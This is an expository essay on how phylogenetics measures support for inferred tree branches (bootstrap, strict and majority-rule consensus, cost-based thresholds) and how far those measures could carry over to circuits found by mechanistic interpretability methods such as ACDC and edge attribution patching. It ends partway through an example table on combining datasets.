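# What phylogenetics teaches about quantifying support for inferred model mechanisms

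## Evolutionary trees, circuits and the need for a measure of support

Phylogenetics is the study of how species descend from common ancestors. Its main product is the phylogenetic tree, a branching diagram that biologists today usually infer from DNA. Each tree is an estimate, and some of its branches have far better evidence than others. Biologists therefore print a number, called support, beside each branch to show how well the evidence backs it. They have argued for four decades over how to compute support and what it means.

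Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a similar problem. They try to explain how the parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. The network's developers usually cannot explain this either. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process, and the network learns its own mechanisms. One common form of explanation is a circuit, a small subgraph of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Like a tree, a circuit is an estimate from limited data. Interpretability has no settled way to measure how well the evidence supports each part of a circuit, and the measures that biologists have already tried are a natural place to look for one.

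### From a DNA table to a tree

The data for a tree come as a table. Each row is a species and each column is a site, meaning one position in the DNA. Before the analysis starts, biologists align the sequences so that every column compares the same position across species. Here is a made-up example, far smaller than a real one:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
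| Human | A | C | G | T | A |
| Chimpanzee | A | C | G | C | A |
| Gorilla | A | T | A | T | A |
| Orangutan | A | T | A | C | G |

Suppose biologists know that the orangutan's line split off first, but not which two of the other three species form a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, describes a rooted tree as a series of statements that certain sets of species are clades, any two of which are either nested or disjoint. Each statement can be true or false, so biologists usually attach support to clades rather than to the whole tree.

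Under maximum parsimony, the best tree is the one that needs the fewest changes of letter along its branches. Site 1 needs no change, and site 5 needs one change on any tree. Sites 2 and 3 need one change each if humans and chimpanzees form a clade, and two each otherwise. Site 4, by contrast, needs one change if humans and gorillas form a clade, and two otherwise. The totals are five changes for the human–chimpanzee tree, six for human–gorilla and seven for chimpanzee–gorilla, so the human–chimpanzee tree is the most parsimonious.

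Under maximum likelihood, the best tree is the one that makes the observed table most probable, given a model of how DNA changes over time. Bayesian inference combines that probability with a prior, which is the probability given to each tree before seeing the data. The best tree is then the one with the highest probability once the data are included.

*Bootstrapping Phylogenetic Trees* (Holmes, 2003) gives the number of possible rooted trees for n species as (2n − 3) × (2n − 5) × … × 3 × 1. Four species have 15 possible trees, few enough to check by hand, but ten species have more than 34 million. For larger datasets, biologists therefore rely on programs that search for good trees without scoring every one.

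The tree with the fewest changes does not show how close the alternatives came. In the made-up table, deleting either site 2 or site 3 leaves the human–chimpanzee and human–gorilla trees tied at four changes. The diagram would look the same if two hundred sites had favoured the human–chimpanzee clade and one had conflicted with it. Holmes gives a larger example with four species and 60 sites, in which one tree needed 43 changes, fewer than any other. After she altered one of the 240 letters in the table, three trees tied at 43.

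### From a network to a circuit

Most circuit research concerns language models, networks that predict how a text continues. The usual design, the transformer, has two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it, so any later component can read that output.

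Researchers represent this as a computational graph, in which the nodes are components and each edge passes information from one component to another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. A circuit for a task is a sparse subgraph of the model's full graph.

One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should continue with "are", not "is". Each clean prompt like this has a corrupted counterpart that calls for the other verb, here "The key on the cabinet". The researchers also need a metric for how well the model does the task, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Circuit discovery then takes three steps.

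First, the researchers score every edge, most directly by activation patching. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations, the numbers that pass between components. Then they run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activation on one edge with the stored value. If the metric falls from, say, 0.6 to 0.2, the edge has an effect of 0.4 on this prompt. If the metric stays at 0.6, the edge seems not to matter for this prompt.

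Every edge needs its own run on every prompt, and the agreement dataset of Hanna and colleagues has 2,000 examples. Exact scores for all of GPT-2 small would take about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore often use a gradient approximation:

effect of an edge ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇M

Here z and z′ are the edge's clean and corrupted activations, and ∇M is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of the receiving component. Computing this estimate for all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

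Second, they average the scores over prompts, because an edge can matter for one prompt and not for another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this average estimates the edge's expected effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, of which the dataset is a finite sample.

Third, they keep the top edges. The simplest rule is to sort edges by the absolute size of their scores and keep the first k. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search, tried sizes from 30 edges upwards, and then deleted any node left without an incoming or outgoing connection. They wanted circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. The researcher chooses the size. If k is 300, the 301st edge is left out even if its score is almost the same as the 300th edge's.

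### Faithfulness and overlap

Researchers mostly judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. In the test that Hanna and colleagues use, every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. They normalise the result as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. If b is 0.6, b′ is −0.4 and the circuit reaches 0.5, its faithfulness is 0.9.

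A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on average, and values above 1 occur when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The result also depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Some researchers set activations outside the circuit to zero, and others replace them with an average or a corrupted value. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that switching between these options can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

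*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a faithful circuit can support the behaviour, but the intact model may not depend on it, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed.

Faithfulness is measured for one circuit at a time, so two circuits with quite different edges could each score 0.9. To compare their structure, researchers use the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no common edge to 1 for identical circuits. Suppose one circuit has edges a, b, c, d and e, and another has c, d, e, f and g. They share three of seven edges, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

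Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 90 edges score 90/110, or 0.82, on the index, rather than 0.90. The index also treats every edge as equally important. Hanna and colleagues warn that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, because some circuits they tested shared many components with a trusted reference circuit but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

### Discovery methods, old and new

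Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, patching one component after another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC that automates the search. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing edges one at a time by patching. It restores an edge only if removing it shifts the model's predictions by at least a set threshold.

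In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues also noted that the result of one of their experiments depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it considers. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with the gradient approximation and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. In a small model, the estimated scores correlated only weakly with the exact ones (an R² of 0.27). EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two out of three tasks, and it was much faster.

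EAP can give an important edge almost no score, because the slope at the clean prompt can be close to zero even when patching the edge would change the output a great deal. Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. With five points, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks.

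Newer methods beat these three on benchmarks, but people still use them. CircuitKIT, a software library Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, contains thirteen discovery algorithms. EAP-IG is the recommended default, and EAP and ACDC are among the six that the developers have tested across several model families. Researchers do not agree on which to prefer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, chose ACDC for a study of text copying. In all but their smaller models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

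The leading newer methods learn which components to keep. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that gradient-based scoring and learned masks did best at locating circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one score per component or edge. Each training step draws a random circuit size and adjusts the scores so that the top-ranked parts at that size preserve the behaviour. In September 2026 the method led the MIB leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so a method whose circuits exactly matched the full model at every size would get about 1. Much of the lead therefore comes from circuits that overshoot the model they are meant to reproduce.

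Vaidyanathan and colleagues address a different problem, which is that scoring components one at a time is misleading when a backup takes over as soon as the researcher patches the main component. In GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence, the backup heads outscored the main ones, 0.74 to 0.14, when the researchers scored each head alone. When they held other components fixed so that these could not compensate, the main heads led 1.16 to 0.60. Their method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of components together. On MIB's public test data, it beat the released Matryoshka circuits on three measures, including one that penalises overshooting.

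Researchers also differ over what should count as a node. Anthropic (2025) traces circuits between features, interpretable building blocks that researchers extract from a model's activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use single neurons. They found that about 200 neurons almost fully reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

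The scores from all these methods measure importance, which is not the same as support. An edge can have a large average effect because it matters a great deal in a few prompts, and it would then drop out of the circuit in a new sample without those prompts. Another edge with a smaller average effect may matter a little in every prompt and so appear in the circuit from every sample.

### One published answer

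Felsenstein opened his 1985 paper with a complaint about his own field: "It is rare that any attempt is made to put a confidence interval" around an inferred tree. Most methods produced one tree or a few, and biologists rarely looked beyond the trees that tied for best. He thought this badly understated the uncertainty. He cited an earlier calculation by Cavender for four species and twenty characters (observed traits or DNA sites), in which a rival tree counted as significantly worse only if it needed at least nine more changes than the best one.

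The habit had changed by 2003, when Holmes reported that journals generally required bootstrap support values, much as clinical trials had to report p values. The bootstrap is a resampling method that the statistician Efron introduced in 1979 and Felsenstein adapted to trees.

Méloux and colleagues make almost the same complaint about interpretability in 2026: "circuit discovery results are seldom reported with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses." They describe a published circuit as a point estimate, a single structure that a researcher derives from one finite dataset with one set of choices, and they show that modest changes to the dataset or the choices can produce a different circuit. This variation is easy to miss because researchers, as Makou and colleagues observe, speak of "the" circuit for a task, as if each model had exactly one. Readers of a paper that reports a single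 circuit learn which edges it includes, but not which would be included again with a new sample of prompts or a different discovery method.

Some researchers already use stability without reporting it as support. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on locating circuits in which the entries that did particularly well combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. A few papers do report stability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things, repeats circuit discovery on three randomly drawn datasets and finds overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. This suggests that those circuits are stable as wholes, although three runs are few. However, the overlap between whole circuits does not measure the support for any particular edge,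 and repeating one method on new data cannot show whether another method would keep the same edges.

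## How far circuit discovery resembles tree inference

The case for borrowing support measures from phylogenetics is an argument from analogy. Biologists and interpretability researchers both use a fixed procedure to infer a structure from a finite sample. Each structure has parts that can be right or wrong separately, and both structures are supposed to describe something real. If all this holds, a measure of how well the data support a clade should also work for an edge in a circuit.

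The likeness between the procedures holds up best. In their 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues write a discovered circuit as

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

where Ŝ(e) is the average score of edge e over the dataset, Λ stands for settings such as the sparsity threshold, and A is the rule that selects edges. A tree-building program likewise turns a table and some settings into a tree. In both cases a small change in the data either leaves the structure as it was or makes it jump. Changing one letter turned one best tree into three in Holmes's example, and a circuit changes when two edges near the cut-off swap ranks. To look for such jumps, a researcher only has to rerun the procedure on altered data.

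*The Astrobiology Primer* (2006) describes bootstrap support as relative to a given model of evolution and a fixed method of building trees. Support for an edge in a circuit would likewise be relative to the method used to discover the circuit.

### What corresponds to what

| Phylogenetics | Circuit discovery | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Prompt, with its corrupted counterpart | One prompt is enough to score every edge, while one site usually fits many trees equally well |
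| Clade | Edge | Clades in a tree must nest or be disjoint |
| Tree | Circuit | The number of species fixes the size of a fully resolved tree, while researchers choose the size of a circuit |
| Model of evolution | Intervention method | The model gives the probability of the data, while the intervention determines what researchers measure |
| Tree-building program | Discovery algorithm | Most tree programs compare whole trees, while many discovery algorithms score edges one at a time |
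| True history | True mechanism | Several circuits may be equally adequate |

Interpretability researchers who treat a circuit's edges like a tree's clades must first decide what counts as a component. Biologists choose which species to include in a tree, but they do not have to decide what counts as a species each time they build one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for individual examples of a task in five language models. Circuits made of whole components used much the same units from example to example, but circuits for different tasks also consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. High support for an MLP block may therefore mean only that the model uses that block for nearly everything.

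The match between models of evolution and intervention methods is the loosest in the table. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on, while swapping their values left that signal nearly intact. A researcher would therefore include these neurons in a circuit for naming capitals if they used zeroing but not if they used swapping.

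Biologists can also get different trees from different models of evolution, but those trees are rival answers to one question about ancestry. Zeroing and swapping answer different questions about the network, so the two researchers could both be right.

### One history, many adequate circuits

A group of species has one branching history, apart from exceptions such as hybridisation, in which two lineages merge. If two trees fit the data equally well, at most one is correct, and more data should help to decide between them. *A consistency lemma in statistical phylogenetics* (2015) proves a version of this for bootstrap support, the share of resampled datasets whose analysis recovers a branch. If a tree-building method meets a certain condition for statistical consistency, the support for every true branch approaches 100% as the number of independent sites grows.

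No such result could hold for circuits if a behaviour has no single true circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether behaviours have one. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria.

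The researchers needed networks small enough to count the explanations by exhaustive search, so they trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subgraph as a standalone network, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

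They also searched in the other direction, starting from algorithms. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A and not B, or B and not A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they took the value of a step from one input and inserted it while processing another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to place them in the network.

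As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds because these experiments tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

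Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Preferring sparser circuits did not narrow the candidates to one.

These results are less damaging to edge support than they first appear, because edge support concerns only which connections a circuit contains, and the 45,543 explanations are different interpretations of only 85 circuits. Those circuits may also overlap heavily, since two that differ by a single connection count separately. Counting how many circuits contain each connection would identify any that occur in all 85, which the network needs to compute XOR perfectly.

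The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues did train a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but they could exhaustively search only its last few layers, which alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2025 study used simple models and a different notion of circuit from theirs, but they found the same problem in GPT-2, where two circuits with perfect accuracy on one task shared only 4.1% of their edges.

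Ties also mean different things in the two fields. When two trees fit equally well, biologists do not know which is right, but when two circuits fit equally well, the network may really use both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several causal pathways exist and each is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A clade that appears in half of the inferred trees is either in the true tree or not, whereas an edge that appears in half of the discovered circuits may belong to one of two real pathways.

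The difference that most weakens the case for borrowing from phylogenetics is that there may be no single true circuit. If there isn't, support cannot be the probability that an edge belongs to it, though it can still measure how reliably a procedure selects the edge. In 2026, Méloux and colleagues distinguished non-identifiability, which would remain even with infinitely many prompts, from instability, some of which may come from small samples or rough approximations. Support can reveal instability, but it can miss non-identifiability completely. If two circuits are equally good and an algorithm always picks the same one, every edge in that circuit will get 100% support.

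### A probability model of the data

Most modern methods of tree inference start from an explicit model of how the data arose. Holmes describes the usual model, which has between one and six parameters. A DNA letter at the root of the tree passes down every branch and is more likely to change on longer branches. Given a tree and the mutation rates, biologists can calculate the probability of any DNA table.

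Phylogeneticists can also simulate data tables from a tree they have chosen. They can then check a support measure by counting how often clades with, say, 90% support are in that tree.

Circuit discovery mostly has no equivalent of the likelihood used in tree inference. A circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more or less well, but it does not assign a probability to the effects that researchers measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that nobody has yet formalised interpretability as an explicit problem of statistical inference. Without a probability model, researchers cannot calculate a likelihood, so they cannot calculate a posterior probability for an edge.

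The lack of a probability model does little harm to other measures of support. Maximum parsimony also doesn't use a model of evolution, but biologists still compute bootstrap support for parsimony trees, as Holmes does in her four-species example. Consensus methods need only a collection of structures to compare.

Biologists need a model of evolution partly because they cannot observe the ancestors of living species and have to reason back from today's DNA. Interpretability researchers can do without some of what such a model provides, because they can inspect every activation in a neural network. With enough computation, they can measure the exact effect of an edge on a given prompt.

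Simulated DNA also has a rough counterpart in networks that researchers build around a known, hand-crafted circuit. They could compute edge support in such a network and check it against that circuit. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume each task has one correct mechanism. That assumption may be reasonable for a network built to contain one, but a support measure that works well on such a network could still be overconfident about an ordinary trained network.

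### New data and direct interventions

Biologists can sequence more DNA, but they can't rerun evolution to see whether it would leave the same evidence. The bootstrap imitates new data by resampling the sites they already have. In its basic form, it assumes that sites are independent draws from one distribution. Holmes explains that real DNA violates this assumption because some regions change together and some sites vary much more than others. When sites depend on each other, the table contains less evidence than the same number of independent sites would.

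Prompts can satisfy the assumption by design. For standard tasks, researchers have programs that generate prompts, for example by putting random names into sentence templates. If the program makes each draw independently, the prompts are independent. Méloux and colleagues used such programs to generate new datasets as well as resampling existing ones. A researcher who reports 90% support for an edge could check that figure by generating a hundred new datasets and counting how many yield the edge.

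Support measured on generated prompts applies only to the kinds of prompt that the generator can produce. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from one variant of a task often fail on another variant of the same task. An edge might have 100% support across a million prompts from one template and still be irrelevant to differently worded prompts.

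Researchers can also intervene on the network itself. In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. The models normally answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied the activations of twelve neurons from a question whose answer was "Simba" into the models' processing of the riddle, which made them prefer "Simba".

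Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons and found the smallest one that changed the preferred answer. Biologists have no comparable way to test a clade. The smallest subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

Researchers still need to quantify support even when they can test a model's parts directly. Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impossible. The 68 edges that ACDC kept for the Greater-Than task have about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets. Each test also uses a limited set of prompts, so its result is an estimate.

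A better use of interventions is to check whether support is evidence of a learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomised weights, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for those. If edges in a randomised network had as much support as edges in the trained one, the support would not be evidence of a learned mechanism. A comparison with only 20 randomised networks can give a p value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21.

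Interpretability researchers can generate data and intervene on models, which strengthens the case for borrowing phylogenetics' methods for measuring support. They can satisfy an assumption that biologists can meet only loosely, and they can check the resulting support values in ways that biologists cannot.

### Clades constrain each other, edges do not

Any two clades in a tree are either nested or disjoint, so support for one clade limits support for any clade that conflicts with it. If humans and chimpanzees form a clade in 70% of a collection of trees, humans and gorillas can form one without chimpanzees in at most 30%. Biologists can find the strongest conflicting clade and compare the support for the two. Because of the same constraint, the clades that each appear in more than half of the trees can always be combined into one majority-rule consensus tree.

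Circuit edges have almost no such restriction. The enumeration study by Méloux and colleagues defines a circuit as any subgraph with at least one path from an input to an output. Suppose two edges each appear in half of the discovered circuits. They may always appear together, as consecutive steps of one pathway, or never together, as alternatives to each other. Each edge would have 50% support in both cases, and researchers would have to count how often the two appear together to tell the difference.

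Support for an edge also depends on how large the researcher allows the circuit to be. A fully resolved rooted tree of n species always contains n − 2 clades, not counting the single species and the whole group, but a circuit has no fixed number of edges. An edge that ranks between 320th and 380th in every sample of prompts has 0% support if circuits contain 300 edges and 100% if they contain 400. Edge support is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the circuit size, or the threshold that determines it.

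This difference weakens the case for measures that assemble well-supported parts into a new structure, because edges that are each well supported may not form a working circuit together. Researchers can still compute support for each edge, and the difference makes this easier. Biologists have to search for the best tree again for each resampled dataset, whereas researchers who score edges separately only need to recalculate the scores and apply the same cut-off.

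### The comparison in the literature

Circuit researchers do not seem to have compared circuit discovery with phylogenetics. Their work on stability relies on general statistics. Méloux and colleagues cite Efron and Tibshirani on the bootstrap and mention analogies with neuroscience, biology and physics, but not with tree inference. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use bootstrap samples to calculate ordinary confidence intervals for edge scores.

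Circuit researchers who draw on the life sciences use ideas from outside phylogenetics. Makou and colleagues liken redundant circuits to degeneracy, the biological term for different structures that perform the same function. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks when two models have the same circuit and compares the problem with matching regions between brains.

AI researchers have used phylogenetic methods to reconstruct the ancestry of language models, which developers often create by modifying earlier ones. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as a variant of that gene. They calculate a genetic distance between models from how often the models continue prompts the same way, and build a tree from the distances. For five models from the Mistral family, the tree had the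 correct branching order. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree of models, using a different measure of distance. Both papers concern the ancestry of whole models, not the mechanisms inside them.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) comes closest to measuring support for circuits the way phylogenetics measures it for clades. Parekh prunes one graph under several settings and records the share of settings in which each edge survives. Parekh calls the edges that always survive the "strict consensus", the same term biologists use for the clades that occur in every tree in a set. But Parekh adapts the method from stability selection, a statistical technique for choosing variables, and cites no work on phylogenetics.

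## Strict and majority-rule consensus

Biologists often have many trees to summarise. Several trees may tie for best on the same DNA table, as three did in Holmes's altered example. Different genes, or resampled versions of one table, can also yield different trees. A consensus method combines them into a single tree that shows where they agree. Bryant's *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics* traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Edward Adams and surveys the many methods that followed.

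The two simplest consensus methods are strict consensus, which keeps the clades found in every tree, and majority-rule consensus, which keeps the clades found in more than half of them. Bryant illustrates both with three trees of four species. The table below lists each tree's clades, except for the clade of all four species, which every tree contains.

| Clade | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Share of trees |
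|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | no | yes | yes | 67% |
| {a, b, c} | yes | yes | no | 67% |
| {b, c} | yes | no | no | 33% |
| {a, b, d} | no | no | yes | 33% |

Majority-rule consensus keeps {a, b} and {a, b, c}, which together make up tree 2. Strict consensus keeps none of the four clades, so its tree shows all the species branching from one point. Biologists usually take this to mean that the branching order is unresolved, not that one ancestor split into four lineages at once.

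The last column is a simple measure of support, and the two rules are cut-offs on it. What a percentage means depends on where the trees came from. If the three trees tied for best on one data table, 67% means that two of three equally good explanations of the same data include the clade. If they came from three genes, 67% means that the trees from two of the genes include it. The figure is not the probability that the clade is real in either case.

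### Clades found in most trees cannot conflict

Margush and McMorris proved in 1981 that majority-rule clades always form a tree. Suppose a collection has k trees, and clades X and Y each occur in more than k/2 of them. If no tree contained both, the collection would have more than k trees, so at least one tree must contain both. Any two clades in one tree are nested or disjoint, so X and Y do not conflict.

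Any two majority-rule clades are either nested or disjoint, and this pairwise condition is enough for all of them to fit in one tree. A biologist can build the tree by starting with the whole set of species and placing each clade inside the smallest other group that contains it.

The argument fails at exactly one half. If one tree has the clade {a, b} and another has {a, c}, each clade occurs in half of the trees, and no tree can contain both. Some programs also add clades that lack a majority, to make the consensus tree look more complete. They consider clades from most to least frequent and accept each one that is compatible with those already chosen. Bryant points out that ties are a problem for this method. Given only the two trees above, the program Phylip returns a result that depends on their order in the input file.

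### What happens as the collection grows

Suppose each tree independently contains a given clade with probability 0.95. The clade then occurs in all k trees with probability 0.95ᵏ, which is 63% for nine trees but 0.6% for 100. Adding trees can remove clades from a strict consensus but never add any. Two strict consensus trees are therefore hard to compare unless they summarise the same number of trees.

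The same clade passes the majority threshold in over 99.99% of collections of nine trees. Majority-rule consensus becomes more stable with more trees. A clade with a probability of 0.6 passes in 73% of collections of nine trees and about 98% of collections of 101. With enough trees, majority rule keeps the clades with a probability above one half, while strict consensus loses every clade with a probability below 1.

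Strict consensus can be severe on real datasets. In *War and Peace in Phylogenetics*, Levasseur and Lapointe (2001) reanalysed 15 published studies, each with two to eight datasets for the same species. For each study, they built one tree per dataset and then a consensus of those trees. In one study, with eight datasets and 17 species, the majority-rule tree had 8 of the 14 possible internal branches and the strict consensus had none. In the three studies with only two datasets, the two rules gave the same tree, because a branch found in more than half of two trees must be in both.

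A single misplaced species can also leave a strict consensus completely unresolved, even when the trees agree about how all the other species are related. Consider the trees (((((a, b), c), d), e), f) and ((((b, c), d), e), (a, f)), in which each pair of brackets encloses a clade. They differ only in where they place a. Yet they share no clade except the whole group, because every smaller clade in the first tree includes a, and moving a breaks up each of them.

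Bryant credits Nelson and Swofford with the observation that independently derived trees are unlikely to share clades by chance. Only one in 347 of the possible rooted trees for ten species contains a given clade of five, so agreement between independent trees is strong evidence against chance. However, trees from the same data or the same biased method are not independent, and they may agree on a clade for a reason unrelated to ancestry.

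### Weighing false clades against missed ones

Why should the cut-off be one half? Berry and Gascuel (1996), in *On the Interpretation of Bootstrap Trees*, answered by comparing the costs of two mistakes. A biologist can report a clade that is false or leave out one that is true. Suppose that a false clade costs λ times as much as a missed one, and that a clade has probability p of being true. Reporting it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p), and omitting it has an expected cost of p. Reporting is the better choice when

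λ(1 − p) < p, or equivalently p > λ/(λ + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is majority rule. The threshold rises to 80% if reporting a false clade is four times as bad as omitting a true one, and to 95% if it is 19 times as bad. As λ grows, the threshold approaches 100%, so strict consensus suits someone who would omit any number of true clades to avoid reporting a false one.

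The formula requires the probability that a clade is true. Berry and Gascuel used bootstrap support in its place and studied how closely the two correspond.

Holder, Sukumaran and Lewis (2008), in *A Justification for Reporting the Majority-Rule Consensus Tree in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, gave a parallel argument for Bayesian inference. Bayesian programs produce a large sample of trees in which more probable trees appear more often. The share of sampled trees with a clade is then an estimate of the clade's probability, given the data, the model of evolution and the prior. Holder and colleagues wrote the cost of a false clade as α and the cost of a missed one as 1 − α, so that λ equals α/(1 − α). The expected cost of reporting a tree T is then

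K + Σ (α − P(b))

where the sum runs over the clades b in T, P(b) is the probability of each, and K is the same for every tree. Including a clade lowers the cost if its probability is above α and raises it otherwise. If α is at least one half, the clades above the threshold never conflict, so a single tree can contain them all. That tree has the lowest expected cost.

When the threshold for including a clade is below one half, the clades that meet it may conflict. The biologist then has to find the best compatible set. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

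This justification depends on judging a tree clade by clade. If every wrong tree were equally bad, however small its error, the best choice would be the single most probable tree. Holder and colleagues constructed a case with five species where the two approaches give different results. The most probable tree had a probability of 27%, and so did each of its two internal branches, because no other tree contained them. Another tree had a probability of 25%, but each of its internal branches had a probability of 49% because it also appeared in other trees. Majority rule would report none of these branches, since all of them fall below 50%.

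Biologists have disagreed over which kind of summary to prefer. Wheeler and Pickett argued that summarising clade by clade exaggerates support. *Choice of topology estimators in Bayesian phylogenetic analysis* (2008) replied that Wheeler and Pickett had misinterpreted the summary statistics.

Simulations show how much the choice matters when data are scarce. *The Efficacy of Consensus Tree Methods for Summarizing Phylogenetic Relationships* (O'Reilly and Donoghue, 2017) simulated 100 datasets of 100 two-state characters each on a known tree of 36 species and compared three summaries of the Bayesian sample for each dataset. One of these, the maximum clade credibility tree, is the sampled tree whose clades have the highest combined support. The table below gives the averages.

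| Summary | Clades reported | False clades | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-rule consensus | 22 | 2.7 | 11.9% |
| Maximum clade credibility tree | 35 | 10.5 | 30.1% |
| Most probable sampled tree | 35 | 14.8 | 42.3% |

On average, the maximum clade credibility tree contained about five more true clades than the majority-rule tree, but also about eight more false ones. Majority rule is therefore the better choice unless missing a true clade is at least one and a half times as bad as including a false one. With 10,000 characters the choice hardly mattered, because only about 0.1% of the clades were false with each of the three methods.

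### The case against consensus

In their 1991 paper *Against Consensus*, Barrett, Donoghue and Sober attacked the use of consensus to combine trees from different datasets. As Bryant summarises the objection, the consensus need not be the most parsimonious tree for the combined data. It can even contradict that tree, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a fifth species, known to have split off first, has the original letter at every site. The table counts the sites at which some of the other four species share a new letter.

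| Species that share a new letter | Sites in dataset 1 | Sites in dataset 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b and d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a and c | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| b and d | 3 | 2 | 5 |

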